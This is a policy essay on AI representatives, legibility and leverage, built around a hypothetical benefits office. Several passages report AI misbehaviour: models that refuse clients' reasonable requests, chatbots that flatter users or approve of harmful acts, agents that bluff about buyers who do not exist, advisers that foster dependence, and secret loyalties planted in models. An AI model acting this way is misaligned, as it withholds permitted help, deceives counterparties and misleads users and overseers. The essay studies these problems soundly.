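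A representative can also fail its client without any outside interference. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as selling a car without revealing the lowest price the owner would accept. Nine models failed their clients in at most a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused the client's own reasonable requests. Methods that made models better at keeping secrets also made them refuse more often.

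Competition between providers may even reward AI representatives that flatter their users, who might mistake the flattery for loyalty. Stanford (2026) describes a study in *Science* which found that chatbots often approve of what users have done, even when it is harmful or illegal. Users became more convinced that they were right, and still preferred the agreeable AI.

### Critch's objection to loyal AI

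Even perfectly loyal representatives might make society worse. In Critch's phrase, they would be "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency, which does not automatically make a society healthier and might hasten its destruction.

If 500 parents' AI representatives all appealed against one school's admissions decisions, the school could not read every appeal, though each may be justified and well argued. It would buy AI to answer them, and soon no parent could tell how the school allocates places, even though every family would be better represented than before.

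Critch would build AI to fit into society from the start. Such a system would be transparent, and people other than its user could see that it was beneficial and fair. Critch expects that people would otherwise fight over what other people's systems are doing.

One reply is that a wise representative would show restraint because its client has to live in the same society as everyone else. Critch accepts that a very loyal AI might work this out, but does not want to rely on it. The reply is also weak where restraint puts the client at a disadvantage. A parent whose representative holds back may lose the school place to a parent whose representative appeals.

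Pan and colleagues found some evidence for Critch's concern. When agents had a user to consult, they misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often, for example by threatening to turn to buyers who did not exist. But this misbehaviour was not linked to better deals, so a rule against it would probably do clients little harm. Lawyers already work under a similar rule, since they represent one side but may not lie to the court. Pattison and colleagues would also require agents to disclose whom they act for and why. Rules like these would meet part of Critch's demand without making representatives neutral, though they would not reduce the number of appeals.

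### What is known about dependence on AI advice

Many people already do what AI advises. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the figure was 60% even for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

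Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful reliance on AI in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They use "disempowerment" in a narrower sense than a lasting loss of influence. They call people disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, or if their judgments or actions do not fit their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which exists, for example, when an AI confirms a user's delusions or a user lets the AI make all their moral judgments.

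Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When the researchers included moderate cases and all three kinds of potential, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% for those about software. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and regretted it immediately. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always tell the AI.

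The problem also seems to be growing. Moderate and severe cases became more common among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The data don't show how much of the increase came from changes in the AI, in its users or in who chose to leave ratings. Users rated conversations with potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. They gave low ratings when they had acted against their values but high ratings when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

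These figures come from separate conversations, while a representative might advise the same person for decades. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a longer relationship. In the model, a person follows the adviser's suggestions some fraction of the time and otherwise does what they would have done without them. The adviser seeks the person's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person rely on it more.

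In Oberman's example, encouraging reliance at the start lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 units but raises it by 0.01 in every later round, because people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a relationship of 15 rounds, the extra approval from the 14 later rounds is worth about 0.097, less than the initial loss, so the adviser never encourages reliance. With a 16th round, the extra approval is worth about 0.102, so the adviser does encourage it.

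A safety test before release would miss this, because people's reliance grows afterwards and each message looks harmless. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive. A fixed cap on how far people follow the adviser limits how much more control they can lose. Neither measure undoes the effects of past advice or restores skills people have lost through disuse.

Wiping the memory would also ruin the representative Greenblatt has in mind, which has to know its client well. Oberman's result depends on an adviser that seeks approval, so a better remedy may be to stop training representatives to please their users. Providers would find that hard if customers preferred representatives that pleased them.

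### When an adviser replaces understanding

People can rely on an adviser without losing their understanding. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowering when someone forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, because the person can still see the world accurately and live by their own values. Oberman describes a driver who follows an assistant's directions for a year and can no longer work out the route alone. That driver has lost a skill, but would still notice if they arrived in the wrong town.

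Political and financial advice often lacks such an obvious check. One way to tell whether an adviser has replaced a person's understanding is to ask whether that person could find a mistake without the adviser's help. Suppose a representative tells a tenant not to sign a lease because clause 14 lets the landlord raise the rent by 8% in June. The tenant can read clause 14 and now understands the lease better. If the representative says only that the lease is bad, the tenant may be wise to trust that advice, as people trust a good lawyer, but the tenant's protection then depends entirely on the representative's competence and loyalty.

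Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents could reduce dependence by explaining their reasoning and teaching their users. They also expect people with the fewest alternatives to depend on agents most. Someone with only a free representative can't ask a human lawyer for a second opinion, as a rich client can. Explanations can also make people trust wrong answers, so a public scheme could give everyone a second adviser, built on another company's model, and show them where the two disagree.

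### Representatives in Alder and Birch

Residents of Birch do not know when to shut down their water utility. Their AI representatives could read the utility's logs and tell them. This would improve their decisions, but the residents would understand more only if they could also judge the warning. The town could test this by showing residents a sound warning and a false one, with the evidence for each, and asking which they would act on.

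Explanations would do little for Alder's residents, who lack control rather than information. Their representatives could organise households to withhold payment, giving them leverage they do not have now. So a representative could help whichever account is true, but in different ways. A government that paid only for an advice service would help Birch but do little for Alder.

Better AI would improve both the residents' representatives and the utility's. It could still leave Alder's residents with nothing to withhold, if the utility stopped needing their money. In Birch, residents who had let their representatives handle every dispute for ten years might not notice if the utility's owner bought the company that supplied the representatives.

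## Where the two agendas conflict

If a government persuaded by both accounts adopted the policies that each supports, some of those policies would undo others. A measure that helps people understand an institution can also make the institution depend less on them, and a measure that lets people obstruct an institution can make it harder to understand.

In a hypothetical benefits office, 1,000 caseworkers decide 500,000 claims a year, or two each per working day. The ministry that runs the office is introducing AI. Claimants want to know why the office refuses their claims, caseworkers want to remain hard to replace, and both groups want some say in how the ministry uses the AI.

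### Writing work down makes it easier to automate

The comprehension account favours having caseworkers explain every decision in writing, so that claimants and judges can follow what the office does. But a model can also learn the job from these explanations, and after two years the office would have a million of them.

The French sociologist Michel Crozier explains in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* (1964) how workers can gain power from knowledge that nobody else has. He studied a state-owned manufacturer where rules determined almost everything, including each worker's tasks and chances of promotion. The main thing the rules could not determine was when a machine would break down. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so production workers and their supervisors depended on them. The maintenance workers protected this position by removing blueprints and repair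 instructions from the factories. New recruits learned each machine's settings from their colleagues.

In Crozier's general account, people who control a source of uncertainty gain power over those it affects, and gain more when little else is uncertain. Experts keep this power only as long as nobody can turn their task into rules, and writing such rules is difficult. French public employees sometimes went on strike by following every instruction to the letter. This paralysed their offices, because managers relied on them to deal with whatever the instructions left out. Written rules alone would therefore not make the caseworkers replaceable, but a model that had also learned from a million examples of their judgment might.

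The caseworkers could try to copy the maintenance workers by writing down as little as possible, but they would struggle to withhold enough, because the office might need notes from only 200 of the 1,000 caseworkers to train a model. Secrecy would also hurt the public. The maintenance workers had power mostly over other workers, such as machine operators waiting for a repair, and a claimant whose caseworker decides by unwritten criteria is in much the same position as those operators.

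*Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a 2026 plan by Meta, the owner of Facebook, to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on US employees' computers. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents to do everyday computer tasks, and said it would not use the data for anything else. It was also preparing to cut up to 20% of its workforce.

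At first employees could not opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Some feared that they were training their replacements, and others feared that the software would record passwords or immigration documents. Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It suspended the programme only after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the suspension on 22 June. Two months later the programme was still suspended, and Meta had indicated that it would be optional if it returned.

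The employees won a 30-minute pause button by protesting, and an embarrassing leak led to the remaining changes. The case is good evidence that employers want this knowledge, but weaker evidence that recording it makes workers replaceable, because Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

Separating kinds of records is one way to soften the conflict. *Two types of bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) distinguishes procedures that help employees master their tasks from those that coerce effort and compliance. A guide to difficult claims would help caseworkers if they wrote and corrected it themselves, while a log of their keystrokes would mostly help someone control them. This distinction explains why staff might welcome some documentation, but it offers little protection from automation, since a model can learn from a helpful guide too.

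Payment is more promising. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reports a suggestion on Chinese state television that the law may need to provide for "digital sharing" if companies keep profiting from AI built on workers' knowledge. The terms would matter a great deal. In the earlier bargaining example, workers' pay fell from 20 to 2.5 a year when AI could almost replace them. If their own notes made that possible, a single bonus of 17.5 would cover only one year's loss, so they would need a yearly payment. They would also have to negotiate before writing the notes, and do so together, because an office that needs only 200 people's notes can buy them from whoever asks for least.

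### More vetoes can make it unclear who is responsible

Suppose the staff union, a council of claimants, the privacy regulator and the finance ministry can each veto changes to the office's software, and an update that would correct a known error in disability claims is blocked. Claimants would know whom to blame if only one body had a veto, but with four, any one or more of them might have blocked the update, and each can blame the others.

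In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993), G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten studied a similar problem in national elections. They proposed that voters punish a government for a weak economy only if they can tell that it was in charge. They examined 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies between 1969 and 1988, and counted responsibility as less clear where several parties governed together, the government lacked a majority, or the opposition controlled a second chamber. The economy had a stronger effect on the governing parties' vote in countries where responsibility was clearer.

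Later tests have produced conflicting results. Terry Royed, Kevin Leyden and Stephen Borrelli re-examined the idea in 2000 and found little support for it. If anything, voters in their results reacted more strongly to the economy under coalitions. Whitten and Harvey Palmer rejected their methods. In *Clarity of Responsibility* (2013), Sara Hobolt, James Tilley and Susan Banducci separated how far a country's institutions divide power from how united its current government is, which the original measure had combined. They found that voters held united governments more accountable for their performance, while the formal division of power made little difference.

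That finding is encouraging for supporters of veto points because it suggests that a country can divide power without confusing voters if a recognisable group of people still answers for the results. But voters notice a recession unaided, while very few follow what software a benefits office uses. The number of bodies involved may therefore matter more for obscure decisions than for the economy.

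If Powell and Whitten are right, extra vetoes also move leverage from one group to another. The claimants' council can stop an update, but voters are less able to punish a minister for bad software because the minister can blame the council. Whether people in general gain leverage then depends on how well the council represents them.

The ministry could reduce the confusion by making each veto traceable. A body that wanted to block an update would have 30 days to publish its refusal, its reasons and the names of those who voted to refuse. Silence would count as consent, and one named official would answer for the outcome, so claimants could quickly find out who was responsible. The deadline would hurt the weakest body most, because a claimants' council run by two volunteers will miss deadlines that a finance ministry can easily meet. Shared decisions are harder to trace. For example, when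 a German works council and an employer settle a dispute before a conciliation board, outsiders may never learn which side insisted on a particular term.

### Spreading AI gives people leverage but makes society harder to follow

If the ministry has the only capable AI system, outsiders have just one system to study, but claimants have nothing to match it. If claimants, charities and landlords have good AI too, they can organise appeals and find errors that the ministry would prefer to ignore. But their systems also add to what everybody else has to understand. Five AI systems can interact in 10 pairs, and 50 systems in 1,225. Most of those pairs might never deal with one another, but nobody would know in advance which ones mattered. This situation underlies Critch's objection to giving everyone a loyal AI.

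Reid and colleagues sort AI agents into three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The third is an open environment, such as the public internet, with no central authority. The risks they consider include agents' messages to one another gradually becoming unreadable to people, and overseers having more to check than they can handle.

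Their middle setting is a compromise. For example, all 50 systems that deal with the benefits office might have to use one public format for claims and appeals, and state whom they act for. A journalist would then need to understand one set of rules and 50 participants instead of up to 1,225 private arrangements. Claimants would keep their own AI systems and could still appeal together. But whoever wrote the rules could quietly limit what those systems may ask for. If the ministry wrote the rules, it might leave out joint appeals.

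It may also be enough for fewer people to keep up. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that some smaller groups, such as journalists and the Supreme Court, are probably more important checks on concentrated power than the general public. Hadshar expects events and information to move so quickly that people will have to use AI to decide what deserves their attention. On this view, a society could be too complicated for most people to follow and still be accountable, as long as some independent people could follow it and the rest had reason to listen to them. That reduces the conflict, but it makes the independence of those few people, and of the AI they use, much more important.

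Drago and Laine want to spread AI partly to keep power dispersed, but they fear that a catastrophic misuse of widely available AI would persuade governments to restrict the technology and put everyone under surveillance. They would therefore fund defences, such as monitoring waste water for new diseases, to give governments less reason to centralise control. If the defences failed, people could lose both their own AI and much of their ability to see what the government was doing with its AI.

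### Understandable AI may replace people sooner

People often avoid software they don't understand, even when it works. *Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans et al., 2019) found that a computer system predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than friends and family did. People were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought human recommendations were easier to understand. If that reluctance protects some jobs, good explanations could remove the protection. A benefits office might face years of complaints from staff and claimants about an opaque program, but it could start reducing its staff within months if the program were clear.

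Caputo's proposal that courts defer to audits could have a similar effect, because a ministry would take less legal risk in replacing caseworkers with an AI that had passed an audit. US agencies already have instructions, in a White House memorandum from April 2025, to "accelerate the Federal use of AI".

Safeguards other than explanations could also speed up adoption. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Giving caseworkers the right to overrule the software might therefore help the ministry introduce it. None of these researchers measured job losses, so it is an inference that acceptance leads to workers being replaced. Cost may matter far more to employers than whether anybody understands the product.

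If the ministry is going to buy AI anyway, claimants are better off with a system they can understand, and a clear explanation may also reveal that a bad system should be rejected. The office can weaken the link further by separating approval of the software from approval of dismissals. A favourable audit could permit only the first, so the union would still have something to negotiate when the ministry proposed job cuts. This would help less once the office no longer needed its staff's cooperation.

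People who own AI shares may oppose disclosure rules that reduce their income. Suppose a rule cuts AI companies' profits and dividends by 2%. Someone who receives $1,000 a year from a public fund loses $20 and is unlikely to campaign over it. Someone who has lost their job and lives on $30,000 a year in AI dividends loses $600. The policy that gives people the most money from AI could therefore create the most opposition to inspecting AI.

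There is some evidence that owning shares changes how people vote. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo randomly gave some Israeli voters financial assets to trade before the 2015 election. Those voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. Jha and Shayo think trading made them consider how conflict affects the wider economy. So shareholders may consider more than the interests of the companies that pay them.

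That is a reason to spread people's holdings widely. Someone who owns a little of every company gains nothing overall when an AI supplier hides a defect that costs its customers more than the supplier saves. But this works only while AI companies are a modest part of the economy. If most profits came from AI, even a fund that owned shares in every company would pay its members mainly out of AI profits.

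### An audit can remove a check on the government

Auditors who look for secret loyalties in AI models could stop a company from staging a coup. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar points out that they could also weaken companies as a check on the government. A well-meaning company might plant a secret loyalty that let it deactivate its systems if officials tried to use them to seize power, and an effective audit would prevent that. Government oversight of AI companies likewise makes a coup by a company less likely but abuse of power by officials easier.

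Suppose, similarly, that the benefits office's software supplier has hidden a limit that prevents anyone from stopping payments to more than 1,000 people in a day. The ministry's auditors find the limit and remove it. The ministry now understands its software better, but it has also removed an obstacle for a minister who wants to cut off a rebellious region before an election.

Both examples are hypothetical, and a secret loyalty is a poor safeguard because the public cannot tell whether a company planted it to defend democracy or to help its own executives. If the limit on payments is a good idea, the legislature can write it into law and require the supplier to build it in openly. Auditors would then check that the limit was still there, and could report to the legislature and publish their findings so that the minister was not the only person who learned how the software worked. Hadshar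 also favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, which would help a legislature or court question what the ministry told it.

Making a hidden limit public still weakens it, because a minister who knows about it can plan around it or persuade a friendly majority to repeal it. Disclosure is probably worthwhile while the legislature and courts are independent, but if they already do whatever the minister wants, the audit only helps the minister.

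### Who can read whom

Some of these conflicts arise because people use the word *legibility* to mean opposite things. The political scientist James Scott popularized the term in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), using it for the ways governments make society readable to officials. In 1849, for example, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered people to take permanent surnames from an official catalogue, which made them easier to track and tax.

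On the comprehension account, citizens should be able to understand institutions. Caputo describes this scrutability as "something like the inverse" of Scott's legibility, which is how readable citizens are to the state. The difference affects bargaining power because people can organise more safely when officials cannot read everything they write, and officials who must explain themselves are easier to challenge. A government that made both itself and its citizens more transparent might leave citizens better informed but with less power to act on what they know.

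A record made for one reader can easily reach another. In one factory, US Food and Drug Administration rules required a computer system that recorded each action during production, and managers saw the records as a way to restore their authority over the operators. Data that Meta had collected to train AI became visible to people across the company. So a legibility requirement should specify what each record must contain, who may read it, and what they may use it for.

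Fixing the direction in this way removes much of the conflict over written work. A claimant needs to know the rule, the evidence and the reason for a refusal, but not the caseworker's keystrokes or typing speed, so the office has no reason to collect these on the claimant's behalf. The office could also ban managers from using the reasons to rank staff or train models. A smaller conflict would remain, because the reasons would still exist and a later ministry could lift the ban.

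The conflict over audits also shrinks if auditors help the legislature and the public understand both the company and the ministry, because the audits then no longer strengthen only the government. A safeguard that depends on secrecy would still fail under a thorough audit, no matter who reads the report.

The other conflicts would remain even if everyone agreed that citizens should be able to understand their institutions. A veto can confuse the citizens it protects. People may adopt AI faster because they can understand it, and they may vote against disclosure because they own the companies affected. The conflict is hardest to resolve when AI is spread among citizens, because much of the activity that becomes difficult to follow is their own. Requiring their AI systems to disclose this activity would help people understand one another, but would also reveal to the state who was planning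 a protest. A rule that made AI agents disclose whom they act for when they deal with others, but kept conversations with their own users private, would protect people better than a general duty to disclose.

### The benefits office under each agenda

Suppose the ministry follows only the comprehension account. It shortens the rules, sends letters stating facts that claimants can check, and makes one official responsible for every decision. It allows no outside vetoes. Caseworkers write full reasons, and after a few years a model trained on those reasons decides nine claims in ten. The office keeps 100 caseworkers for the other 50,000 claims a year. A strike that would once have held up 2,000 claims a day now holds up 200. If the minister cuts benefits by a tenth, claimants know immediately who did it and how much they will lose. They can vote against the minister at the next election, but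 nobody in the office can do much to stop the cut. This design gives up the staff's leverage, and the only leverage it adds for claimants is better evidence for appeals.

If the ministry follows only the leverage account, it keeps all 1,000 caseworkers by law and lets four bodies veto new software. This mainly protects the leverage of the caseworkers, who can still bring the office to a halt, but the first people to suffer are claimants who do not get paid. The public loses much of its understanding of the office, because nobody records how the caseworkers decide, and claimants cannot find out why they were refused or who blocked a correction. If software could have done the work of 900 caseworkers, who cost $70,000 each a year, the law costs the ministry $63 million a year, which gives it a strong reason to seek repeal.

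A combined design could let the software approve claims under short public rules but never refuse one. If it approves 400,000 claims a year, the other 100,000 go to 400 caseworkers. Each caseworker decides one claim per working day instead of two, which leaves time to investigate, and writes reasons that the claimant, the auditors and an appeal judge can read. The office may train a model on those reasons only under a contract with the union that includes a yearly payment.

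The law would also require the office to pay a claimant provisionally if no caseworker had decided the claim within 30 days. Striking caseworkers would then have leverage over the ministry without leaving claimants penniless. A stoppage of 20 working days would hold up 8,000 claims. If half of them deserved refusal and the average benefit were $600 a month, the ministry would soon be paying $2.4 million a month to people who were not entitled to it.

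An elected council of claimants and staff could suspend any change to the software for 60 days if it published its reasons. The minister would then have to make and sign the final decision. Auditors would report to the legislature as well as the ministry, and claimants' own AI systems could submit joint appeals in a public format. The ministry could test the arrangement by planting errors in the cases it sent to caseworkers and asking a sample of claimants whether they could say who was responsible for a decision.

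The combined design compromises on both agendas. It eliminates 600 jobs, and the council can delay a bad change but not prevent it. The staff cost $28 million a year, $21 million more than under the comprehension design, and some money goes to people who should not receive it. Caseworkers now have to explain their refusals, so they lose the protection of knowing things that nobody else knows. Nobody checks the software's approvals one by one, so it could approve people but pay them too little unless auditors looked for this.

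Once AI could investigate difficult claims as well as people do, the ministry would need the 400 caseworkers only because the law required them, and it would want to repeal both that requirement and the provisional payments. Claimants and staff would then need allies outside the office who had a reason to defend the arrangement.

### How the main policies compare

The effects below assume that courts still enforce the law.

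| Policy | Effect on understanding | Effect on leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Helps specialists much more than the public | Little directly, though it could expose hidden loyalties |
| Right to an explanation | Helps when people can check the reasons, but may otherwise just increase their confidence | Some, if people can contest the decision |
| Dossiers and readable records | Help courts and auditors | Provide evidence for appeals, but may help employers automate work |
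| Disclosure laws | Help journalists and auditors if organisations comply | Little without penalties |
| Simple rules and a named official | Help the public see what happened and whom to blame | Help voters, but leave fewer places to stop a decision |
| Technology that needs skilled people | Keeps people who know the work inside institutions | Increases those workers' leverage for a time |
| Laws that require human workers | Help only if the workers make real decisions | Increase those workers' leverage until repeal |
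| Dividends from a public fund | None, and may reduce support for disclosure | Very little |
| Equal voting shares that nobody can sell | A little, through published accounts | Increase owners' leverage over the company |
| Vetoes over land, electricity or software | Can make it unclear who is responsible | Large if the other side has poor alternatives |
| Routine human sign-off | Can hide who or what really decided | None |
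| Clearly worded rights, defended by organisations | Make violations easier to recognise | Increase it while joint resistance can succeed |
| Personal AI representatives | Help people who can check the advice, but many of them together make society harder to follow | Help people organise if they still have something to withhold |
| Audits of AI companies | Help whoever receives the findings | Restrain companies, but may strengthen the government |
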